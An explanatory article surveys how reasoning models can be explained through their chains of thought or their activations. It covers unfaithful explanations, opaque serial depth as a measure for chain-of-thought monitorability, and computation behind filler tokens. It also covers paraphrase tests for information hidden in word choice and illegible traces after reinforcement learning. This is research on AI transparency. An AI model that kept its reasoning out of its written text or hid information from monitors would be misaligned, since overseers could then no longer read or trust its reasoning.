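# Explaining Reasoning Models: Chain-of-Thought Tokens or Internal Representations

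## Reasoning models and the two things one could explain

A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually with reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought (CoT) before it answers. The CoT is everything the model writes between the question and the final answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced the early reasoning model o1 in 2024, reported that performance improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. Someone who wants to explain why such a model gave a particular answer can study the CoT or the computation inside the network that produced each word of it.

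### One token at a time

When a user asks a language model "What is 36+59?", software first splits the question into tokens, which are words, word fragments, digits or special characters. The model's neural network turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, so that the last position can receive information about both 36 and 59. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) uses large collections of artificial neurons to process the information at each position separately. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. The network then outputs a probability for every token that could come next. One run from the tokens so far to these probabilities is called a forward pass.

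A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and starts the next forward pass on the longer text. Because the draw is random, the same question can lead to different chains of thought.

A model that answers 36 + 59 with "95" straight away has to do the whole addition before that token appears. If it first writes "36 plus 60 is 96, minus 1 is 95", it runs a new forward pass for each token, and every pass after "96" has that number in its input. This helps because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers and so can do only a limited number of steps in sequence. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) stated this limit precisely for transformers, the type of network behind most language models, in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. In their task, the input gives a starting point and the links of two separate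 chains of points in scrambled order, and the model must name the last point of the chain it started on. Under standard assumptions of complexity theory, for any fixed number of layers there is a chain length at which no transformer with that many layers can answer reliably in one step. If it can write down the points one after another, even a single-layer transformer can get arbitrarily close to perfect accuracy. This is why some researchers describe the written tokens as the model's computational state.

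### Rewarding only the final answer

A reasoning model is first trained to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Its chain of thought grows long later, during outcome-based reinforcement learning. The model writes several complete attempts at a question, a program checks the final answer of each, and training makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* describes the simplest version, in which a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0.

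The Chinese company DeepSeek published a detailed recipe. To train a model named R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, sampled 16 outputs per question and rewarded a correct answer and a correct format, meaning that markers had to separate the reasoning from the answer. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares the attempts with one another. An attempt with reward $r_i$ receives the advantage

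$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all have the required format, each right one gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, whether or not it helped. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the average response became steadily longer. The company also pointed to an "aha moment", when an intermediate version broke off a derivation with the word "wait" and went back over its steps.

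In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) found a mechanism, in a small case, by which rewarding right answers can lengthen a model's outputs. They trained transformers to compute the parity of 50 bits (whether the number of ones is even or odd). A quarter of the training examples worked through the bits one by one, and the rest gave only the answer. After next-token training, the models reproduced this mixture. Their long outputs were correct, but their short outputs were guesses, right half the time. Out of 1,000 outputs, 250 are therefore long and correct, and about 375 are short and correct by luck. Training on only the correct outputs raises the share of long ones from 25% to 40%, and another round raises it to 57%, even though the reward has no term for length. In the experiments, accuracy went from chance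 to 100% almost at once, while the typical output grew from 1 token to 50. The same behaviour appeared in multiplication and in Llama models on school mathematics.

This account assumes that the model can already produce some good long solutions before reinforcement learning starts. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) found support for this assumption in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model for R1-Zero. On 500 mathematics problems, the base model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "aha". R1-Zero wrote them more often, but responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

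Some of the extra length has less to do with solving problems. Liu and colleagues showed that GRPO, as they formulate it, divides each response's training signal by the response's length. A wrong answer of 10,000 tokens therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets, and wrong answers grow longer during training. When they removed the division, this growth stopped. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) documents growth even on questions that the model always gets right, where every advantage is zero and so provides no signal to change. It argues that practice on hard questions makes the model more likely to write reasoning words in general, and that these words then trigger further reasoning on easy questions too. A long trace may therefore contain a lot of text that the question did not require.

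Outputs do not always get longer during reinforcement learning. In *LORE* (2025), a model trained to judge whether an item fits a search query gave shorter outputs as its results improved. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), plain GRPO shrank the responses almost to nothing. These cases fit the parity mechanism, in which outcome rewards favour long text where written steps raise the chance of a right answer, as they do in mathematics and code.

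The reward also doesn't determine what the steps look like. Ran-Milo and colleagues constructed a transformer that moves back and forth along the correct chain for arbitrarily many steps and still earns almost full reward. In their analysis, training did produce the direct route, provided the training data included enough easy examples. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek-AI added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance.

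### Two explanation targets

An explanation target is the part of a system that one builds an explanation from. Before reasoning models, interpretability researchers mostly studied what happens inside a single forward pass. A single neuron typically responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that often correspond to a single concept a human can name. A circuit is a set of features and the causal links between them.

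Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced such a circuit for 36+59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic. The model answered without any chain of thought. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the network, with 30 million features, and drew a graph of the features that led to the answer. Two pathways run in parallel. One approximates the sum, with features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activating a feature for a sum near 92. The other finds the last digit, using a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two pathways produce 95.

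Because the graph describes the stand-in, the researchers tested it by changing features in the original model. For the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph shows an intermediate step, Texas. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model's output changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is strong evidence that the model uses the intermediate step in that example. But the researchers found the method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing.

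Reasoning models add a problem of scale. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, collected 20 solutions to hard mathematics problems from a 48-layer reasoning model. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At one graph per token, an average solution would need more than 4,000 graphs, and someone would still have to work out how they fit together. Bogdan and colleagues consider a single forward pass too fine a unit for a model that takes its own output as input, and propose sentences instead. A sentence often matches one recognisable step, such as making a plan, recalling a formula or reversing an earlier conclusion.

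The written steps are thus the other thing one could explain. They are in ordinary language and of manageable length, but nothing guarantees that they describe the computation that produced the answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59 to get 95. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This method is correct, but it does not match the two pathways in the graph. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a different process.

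*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) supplies the standard terms for this gap. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. The account of carrying the 1 is plausible but unfaithful. In the paper's higher-stakes example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge has no reason to suspect it.

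Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings therefore cannot measure faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better user performance with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the model when it highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model decided.

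They also argue for asking how faithful an explanation is, for a given model, task and kind of input, rather than judging it simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short enough to be useful leaves information out, so a determined critic can always find an input for which it diverges from the computation. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure degrees of faithfulness. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, existing tests are proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

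### Three separate questions

Unlike the story about carrying the 1, which came after the answer and could not have influenced it, a chain of thought comes before the answer and is part of the input the model uses to compute it. At least three questions must be settled before one can conclude from this that the text explains the answer, though people sometimes draw that conclusion immediately.

**Does the text cause the answer?** Suppose a model writes "36 plus 60 is 96" and then answers 95. An experimenter can change 96 to 86 and let the model continue. If the answer becomes 85, it causally depended on the written number. If the answer is still 95, the model may have computed it by another route, or later text may have corrected the changed number.

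**Does the model use words the way we read them?** Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, distinguish reasoning tokens, the symbols the model uses, from reasoning text, the same symbols as a person reads them. They describe a process that writes every intermediate number ten too high and subtracts the ten before using it. In the example above, "106" would stand for 96. Changing that token would change the answer, so it would pass the causal test, but a reader would still misunderstand it. A sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could in principle serve some purpose other than the one it suggests. But Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on huge amounts of ordinary language may incline models to use words in roughly their ordinary senses.

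**The text may leave out something that mattered.** The forward pass that produces "96" does computation that the text doesn't show. Such omissions are usually harmless, just as a proof can skip routine algebra. They become serious when the omitted factor decided the outcome, as in experiments where a hint in the prompt changes the answer but the chain of thought never mentions the hint.

A chain of thought may be causally necessary and use every word in its normal sense, yet still leave out the decisive influence on the answer. Levy and colleagues conclude that reasoning tokens are an important part of the process that leads to the answer but not a faithful explanation of it. Stated so generally, the second claim fits poorly with the 2020 paper's graded standard, although Goldberg is an author of both papers. The evidence Levy and colleagues cite shows that such text is often incomplete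 or misleading, but some traces could still be faithful enough for particular purposes.

### What an explanation in terms of beliefs would have to deliver

People usually explain one another through beliefs, goals and reasons. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025) asks what it would take to explain AI systems in this way in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. The basic unit is a propositional attitude, which is an attitude such as believing or wanting towards a proposition such as *it is hot outside*. For readers who doubt that AI systems have minds, Chalmers proposes a looser notion under which even a thermostat represents the current temperature and has the goal of reaching a target temperature.

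Such an explanation needs more than a list of active concepts. If features for *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition is not enough either, because a system that represents a war as having happened differs greatly from one whose goal is a war. Chalmers therefore gives the field the task of thought logging, which means keeping a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. A chess program's log might list the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move wins, and then the goal of making that move. A fuller version would add reason logging, which links each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, and mechanism logging, which identifies the internal processes responsible.

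Deciding what belongs in the log requires a theory of what makes an internal state represent something. Chalmers finds that most such theories explain what a state represents by the information it carries or by how the system uses it. Both explanations also apply to written tokens. The token "96" represents 96 for a model if the model tends to write it when the running total is 96 and later forward passes use it as 96.

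No current method produces a thought log. Methods that extract features from activations mostly find concepts, not whole propositions. Probes, small classifiers trained to read a piece of information from activations, can detect propositions, but a researcher generally has to choose in advance what to look for. Chains of thought have an advantage here because they consist of sentences and sometimes state goals and probabilities. Chalmers grants that in the best case they could serve as a kind of thought log.

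But Chalmers sees three shortcomings. Chains of thought are often unfaithful and contain false claims about why the model gave its answer. They are probably very incomplete, omitting attitudes that mattered. They also lack generality. If a system does not reason through written steps, any steps it writes on request play no part in its working, and there is even less reason to expect them to reflect it. The generality objection is weakest for reasoning models, whose text does feed into the answer, but that text can still be unfaithful or incomplete. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 36+59 directly, "the sum is near 92" and "the sum ends in 5" existed only as activations, and a log compiled from the model's own account would have recorded a carried 1 instead.

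## What the token sequence carries between forward passes

A calculation that spans many forward passes needs some way of getting its intermediate results from one pass to the next. Levy and colleagues describe the process with a short formula, in which $S_0$ is the user's input, $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, and $\oplus$ means adding to the end:

$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus \mathcal{M}(S_k)$$

In the addition example, if $S_k$ ends in "36 plus 60 is", then $S_{k+1}$ ends in "36 plus 60 is 96". The formula leaves out the random draw of each token, but we can treat the random numbers as part of the input.

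Levy and colleagues call this view State over Tokens, in which the sequence is the state of the computation, meaning everything the next step needs. They compare the model to a person working on a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and can add one word to the board in each interval. This person would write down intermediate results, but might do several steps mentally before writing anything and might use private abbreviations, so someone else could easily misunderstand the board.

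### The key-value cache

In practice, systems reuse earlier computation when they generate a new token. In every attention layer, the network computes two lists of numbers for each token position, a key and a value. It also computes a query for the newest position, compares it with the keys, and mixes the values, giving the most weight to the positions whose keys match best. Each position's keys and values depend only on the text up to that position, so they stay the same however the text continues. Software therefore stores them in a key-value (KV) cache. This avoids redundant computation but takes up a lot of memory, as Filippova, Grangier and colleagues (2026) note in *Stochastic KV Routing*.

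The model could rebuild a deleted cache from the tokens. In that sense the cache adds no information, and Levy and colleagues conclude that only the tokens persist from pass to pass. But the cache holds results that the text may not show, because its keys and values are activations that later passes read directly. A model could work out a number at one position and use it at a later one without writing it.

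This route only leads upwards through the network. A result that the network computes in layer 30 is available to later positions only from layer 31 onwards. An ordinary transformer has to write a token to process that result again from layer 1.

### What writing adds

The number of layers therefore limits how many sequential steps the network can do without writing tokens, as Ran-Milo and colleagues showed with their scrambled chains. Tracking the order of five cups through a long list of rearrangements is another problem of this kind. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve it in one pass for lists of every length.

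The conjecture concerns a class of problems called TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of simple logic gates can solve it with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and without the number of gates growing too fast. The cup problem is probably outside TC⁰. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers without a chain of thought inside it.

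Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the limit changes with the number of tokens a model may write first. If that number grows only with the logarithm of the input length $n$, the model gains little, and they know of no concrete problem where it helps. If it grows in proportion to $n$, the model can solve the cup problem and every other problem that takes one read through the input and a fixed amount of memory. If it can grow as any polynomial in $n$, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. These results follow from a general relationship, where $t(n)$ is the number of written tokens:

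$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

The left side means that if a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can do a task in $t(n)$ steps, some transformer can do it by writing $t(n)$ tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal prove this by constructing a transformer that carries out one step of the machine per token. The right side means that a Turing machine needs at most about $t(n)^2+n^2$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, to reproduce the work of a transformer that writes $t(n)$ tokens.

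Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, assumed that the network stores each number with a fixed number of digits, as real hardware does. Under this assumption, a transformer that answers at once can compute even less, but one that writes $T$ steps can still compute anything that a circuit of $T$ gates can. They also trained small transformers on four tasks, three of which, including a version of the cup problem, seem to require many steps in sequence. On these three, the models needed many layers or failed outright without a chain of thought, but a few layers were enough with one.

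The theorems show that suitable weights exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction also relies on an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual normalisation step. The theorems don't require the written tokens to make sense to a reader, since a machine can store intermediate results in any encoding.

### Opaque serial depth

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a measure for comparing how much actual models can do in sequence without writing. The measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of operations that does not pass through a point people can interpret, such as a written token.

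To calculate it, one breaks the computation down into operations on at most two numbers and counts along the longest path. Multiplying two numbers takes one step. Adding four numbers takes two, because two pairs can be added at the same time and then their sums, and in general adding $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

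- Each neuron in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which takes 2 steps.
- Each neuron in the next layer multiplies its four inputs by weights, adds the products and applies the function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies and adds, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

The total is 9. Strictly, a network's depth is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody has a practical way to find that circuit for a large model, so the published figures are upper bounds.

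Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers. In 22 of them, attention covers only the last 512 tokens, and each adds 169 steps. The other four cover the whole text of $T$ tokens and add $151 + 2\log_2 T$ steps each. Input and output add 48 more steps, so the total depth is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, or 4,490 at the maximum length of 32,768 tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8 steps. Gemma 3 27B, with 62 layers, reaches 11,662. The researchers also released an automatic calculator, which gives figures about 28% higher than these hand calculations but takes seconds instead of hours.

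Depth grows differently in other designs. In the table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the number of activations per position, and $T_{\text{cot}}$ is the number of reasoning steps.

| Design | What can travel without becoming text | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Activations in the computation of one token | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state that each position hands to the next | $(L + T)\log D$ |
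| Continuous latent chain of thought | Final activations, which return as the next input | $L \cdot T_{\text{cot}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Uninterpretable long-term memory | Stored activations that later queries read | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

The calculated depth depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma drafts a block of tokens at once, then revises the whole block in up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the draft and a set of vectors that people cannot read directly. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a depth of 608,016 if these vectors count as opaque (28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model) and 23,571 if they count as interpretable (1.1 times). The researchers then cut each vector down to the few tokens it weighted most heavily. The model did just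 as well on their benchmarks, and the tokens with appreciable probability were mostly guesses at the final text. This supports the lower figure for DiffusionGemma, though the researchers warn that it may not hold for models trained differently.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, suggest a rule that a company could apply before it trains a model. Tokens count as interpretable if the model first learned to produce them by imitating human-readable data, if it has no extra symbols or vectors to write with, and if nobody has retrained it to treat the tokens as another kind of data. Under this rule, no open-weight reasoning model has an opaque serial depth above 17,000. However, because the rule depends only on where the tokens came from, a chain of thought that turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning still counts as interpretable.

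The two groups also disagree about systems that feed back a blend of several likely tokens instead of a single one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blend as interpretable because it consists of ordinary tokens. Sheffield and colleagues would not, because the model's original training did not include such blends. Under Sheffield and colleagues' rule, 1,000 such steps multiply the depth by 1,000.

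OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said publicly that the computation graphs of its frontier models, including Astra, are within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4's. MBaert's LessWrong post *Recurrent KV-cache sharing may undermine the bounded-depth argument for CoT monitorability* (2026) objects that OpenAI did not clarify whether this meant depth per token or over a whole response. The difference matters for models that run the same layers several times and share one cache across rounds. In these models, a result from a late round can reach an early one without passing through a token, so depth can grow with the length of the response.

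### The case for studying the tokens

If a long calculation has to pass through the text, the text is a natural place to look for its intermediate results. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) bases its methods on this idea. In a talk on the paper, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) say that a chain of thought is to a reasoning model what activations are to a forward pass. They name five things that make reasoning models hard to interpret: serial depth, randomness, discreteness, the lack of gradients, and the question of which unit to analyse.

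Serial depth is a problem because a circuit graph covers one forward pass, while an early step in a long trace may affect the answer only through hundreds of later tokens. Sampling is also random, so each trace is one of many the model could have written. If a researcher changes something and the answer changes too, the cause may be random sampling rather than the researcher's change.

Researchers can't use some of the most convenient tools on the token sequence, because tokens are discrete and sampling them blocks gradients. They can increase an activation by 1%, but no token is 1% of the way from "96" to "86". Many methods also rely on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each activation changed slightly. With the text held fixed, a gradient can still measure influence through the cache, but not what would have happened if the model had written something else.

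As for the unit, Macar and colleagues choose sentences, as Bogdan and colleagues did, and treat them as replacements for intermediate activations.

In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run into another to see what effect they have. Macar and colleagues do the same with text. They take the opening sentences of a chain of thought that the model wrote after seeing a hint, place them after the same question without the hint, and have the model generate many continuations, a procedure called resampling.

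But a list of activations doesn't explain how a network reached its answer. Researchers have to work out an explanation from the activations, and if the analogy holds, they have to do the same with the chain of thought rather than simply read it. Macar and colleagues accept this, and note that text can affect behaviour without straightforwardly explaining what goes on inside the model.

### A state is not an explanation

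Levy and colleagues illustrate the gap with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that turns up in many counting problems. It starts with $C_0 = 1$, and each later number comes from the ones before it:

$$C_n = \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} C_i\,C_{n-1-i}$$

Imagine a program that works like the generation loop. Its input is a request for the sixth number and the numbers so far, and each call adds one more. The state grows from "6th?" to "6th?, 1", then "6th?, 1, 1", and eventually "6th?, 1, 1, 2, 5, 14". The last call computes

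$$1\cdot14 + 1\cdot5 + 2\cdot2 + 5\cdot1 + 14\cdot1 = 42.$$

The program needs all five earlier numbers to do this, but a reader who saw only "1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42" would not know how it got 42, because the sequence doesn't show the multiplications and additions. Another program could write the same sequence by multiplying the latest number by $(4n-2)/(n+1)$. For the sixth number, where $n=5$, that gives $14 \times 3 = 42$.

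Levy and colleagues also imagine a version of the program that computes two numbers per call and writes only the second. It would write 1, 5 and 42 (the paper gives 1, 2, 5, apparently by mistake) and recompute the missing numbers whenever it needed them. They call the belief that the written steps are all the steps there were the "misconception of completeness".

A third version uses the code described earlier, in which every written number is ten too high. It writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and reports 42. Taking the written numbers at face value is the misconception of shared meaning, the assumption that the system uses its symbols the way readers do.

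The text alone does not settle how the answer in the example was produced, but researchers can get evidence about the computation by intervening on the tokens. Suppose an experimenter changes the 5 to a 6 before the last call. The program that uses the sum now gives $14+6+4+6+14 = 44$, while the shortcut program still gives 42 because it uses only the 14.

Engels and colleagues similarly distinguish variable transparency, where people can understand snapshots of a system's state, from algorithmic transparency, where people can use the snapshots to reconstruct how it reached its output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model whose draft changes from "The answer is 8" to "The answer is 7". Readers can understand both drafts but not the reason for the change. They expect ordinary chains of thought to do better, because language models learn from people who often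 write out their reasoning, so the text may contain the method as well as the results. For example, readers learn more from a proof that states which formula it uses than from a list of Catalan numbers.

### How far ordinary meaning can be assumed

The plus-10 program is easy to build by hand, but Levy and colleagues acknowledge that training on ordinary language may keep a model from learning anything like it. Using "96" for 86 would go against what the model has learned and take extra work at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this effect a natural language prior and base their case for readable chains of thought on it.

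Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers weakens the argument, because it favours any token that helps, whether or not a reader would understand it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this pressure is still much weaker than the effect of the original training in current models, but that a large increase in reinforcement learning could change that. This is a judgment about the training process and needs to be checked for each model.

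One way to check whether a model hides information in its choice of words is to replace its reasoning with a paraphrase that means the same to a human reader. The paraphrase would probably destroy any hidden information, but if the model relies only on the ordinary meaning, its answers should be about as good as before. Unfamiliar wording can also make answers worse when nothing was hidden, so researchers may first train the model briefly on paraphrased text.

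Activations also offer some evidence that the written numbers mean what they appear to mean. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) gave DeepSeek V3 small systems of equations and had it write out its steps. They used the logit lens, which translates activations from the middle of the network into their highest-scoring tokens. Across 500 problems, each intermediate value appeared in the activations just before the model wrote it. This evidence is fairly weak, because a network that is about to write "81" has to represent "81" in some form shortly beforehand. The problems were also simple, and DeepSeek V3 had not had reinforcement learning for chains of thought.

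The natural language prior gives much less assurance that the chain of thought is complete, because people skip steps when they write, and training on their writing doesn't teach a model to include every step.

### Computing behind a row of dots

Filler tokens are an extreme case of incomplete text. Researchers put a row of dots, or a sequence such as "1 2 3 4 5", between the question and the answer to test whether the model answers better with it. The filler is the same for every question, so it cannot record any intermediate result.

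Early experiments suggested that filler tokens did not help models reason. When Lanham and colleagues replaced chains of thought with dots in 2023, the models they tested gained nothing. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman's *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use dots, but only if their training includes worked solutions with parts that the model can compute in parallel. Later models benefit without such training. Ryan Greenblatt found that a filler sequence of 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18% to 34% on questions that require chaining three facts.

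Brauer and colleagues studied the effect in open models, whose activations they could inspect. One of their tasks gives equations such as ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21 and asks for 3da − 79. Starting from 51, the model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on this task rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Gains on other tasks were often smaller, and a third model, Qwen 3 480B, barely benefited. Filler placed before the question did not help, which makes sense because those positions cannot attend to the question, which comes later.

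To test whether the model uses what it computes at the dots, the researchers took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. They copied only the KV cache at the dots from the first question to the second. The first question's answer then rose from about 96th to about 11th among the model's candidate answers to the second, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. The tokens at those positions were identical in both runs, so the difference must have come from the activations.

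This is consistent with the claim that the model can rebuild its cache from the tokens, because those tokens include the question. But it shows a limit to treating the tokens as the explanation target. Decoding the dots as a state would reveal nothing, although part of the computation that led to the answer took place at those positions.

The dots also do not let the model exceed the limit on serial steps. In the equation task, the intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as when the model answered immediately, but were spread over more positions. The extra positions give the network more room to work in parallel, but unlike a written "81", a dot brings no new information back to layer 1. Long calculations in an ordinary transformer therefore still depend on written steps.

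Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason can also use filler, including filler they write themselves. Brauer and colleagues told one such model, Kimi K2.5, not to reason in words and showed it a few examples with filler. It wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots, and to 46% when it counted to 25 instead.

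## What reinforcement learning does to the text and to the activations

GRPO, the algorithm used to train R1-Zero, gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. Training on a correct attempt therefore makes its detours and filler more probable along with its useful steps. The useful steps become more probable relative to the rest only because training averages the credit over many attempts.

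### How credit reaches the tokens

Leaving out some refinements for stability, each update moves the network's weights in the direction

$$\sum_i A_i \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(o_{i,t} \mid q,\, o_{i,<t})$$

Here $q$ is the question, $o_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of attempt $i$, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives that token, given the ones before it. The gradient is the change in weights that makes the token more probable. The advantage $A_i$ scales this change, and reverses it if the attempt was worse than average.

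Suppose many attempts reach the same point. Half of them check the last step, and 40% of these succeed. The other half skip the check, and 20% of these succeed. The overall success rate is 30%, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about +1.53 and each wrong one about −0.65. The tokens that start the check receive an average advantage of 0.4 × 1.53 − 0.6 × 0.65 = +0.22, and those that skip it receive −0.22. A word that doesn't affect success receives about zero on average, though in a group of 16 attempts its advantage can be positive or negative by chance.

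Training favours text that helps the model reach right answers. This can make the final answer causally depend more on the chain of thought. But the reward doesn't depend on what the text means to a reader. If a string of nonsense raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, it would get the same credit as a plain English check that raised it by the same amount. The reward also doesn't penalise a trace for leaving out a hint that decided the answer.

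Sullivan and Koller (2026) proved a version of this claim in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*. They define language drift as the distance between what a model writes and what people would write for the same question, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence is large when the model gives very low probability to things people would plausibly write. When only correct answers are rewarded, a model can drift arbitrarily far from human language without the reward ever falling during training. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate a fixed set of examples, limits drift because a model that drifted too far would fit the examples worse. The proof shows that drift is possible under such a reward, but not how often it happens.

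Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift caps the reward a model can reach. This is less alarming than it sounds, because their definition of drift covers the answer as well as the chain of thought. A model that maximises the reward puts all its probability on the best answer, whereas people sometimes give other answers, and this difference alone makes the divergence infinite, so the theorem would hold even if every chain of thought stayed in ordinary English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift can come from the answers alone. They reply that if a model kept writing the wrong reasoning people write on hard problems, and then gave right answers, the reasoning would no longer mean what it means to people. But a model could write correct arguments in clear English that few people would think of, and the measure would count that as drift too.

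### Readable and unreadable traces

The readable style of R1's traces is partly the result of further training. R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese reflected a base model trained on both. *DeepSeek-R1* describes how the company made the next model easier to read:

- It began with thousands of examples of conversational reasoning.
- The reward for keeping to one language equalled the share of words in the chain of thought that belonged to that language.
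- It then sampled new solutions and kept the correct ones, but threw out those with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. About 600,000 reasoning examples remained for fine-tuning.

Phrases such as "Hmm, okay, let me break this down" therefore partly reflect the company's choice of training data. They are poor evidence of what rewarding only the answer produces.

Even after this treatment, some of R1's traces were hard to follow. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, compared 14 models and found that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models' traces were more legible. According to Sullivan and Koller, removing the illegible parts made results in Jose's experiments considerably worse.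 Those parts may have helped the model, but the worse results could also have come from leaving it with a trace unlike anything it would normally write.

The figures for R1 have not replicated well. The LessWrong post *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeated the experiment on hard science questions with the same code but a different company hosting the model. The average illegibility score fell from 4.30 to 2.30, and no trace scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original experiment. Both companies hosted the same trained model, so training cannot explain the difference.

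OpenAI's models provide stranger examples. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The unintelligibility is ours* quotes o3 writing "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". The commenter doubts that this is an efficient shorthand, since it repeats a word. They suspect that o3's style drifted because nothing in training kept it close to human writing. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a fragment of GPT-5's reasoning that includes "But forging above" and "Ear illusions." These excerpts don't show how common such text is or what caused it.

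Large-scale reinforcement learning can also produce orderly text. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model without any human-written reasoning. The model began to divide its work under markers such as "Step 1:" without being told to. On 90 competition problems, a language model judge usually found this model's traces easier to follow than those of four other strong models.

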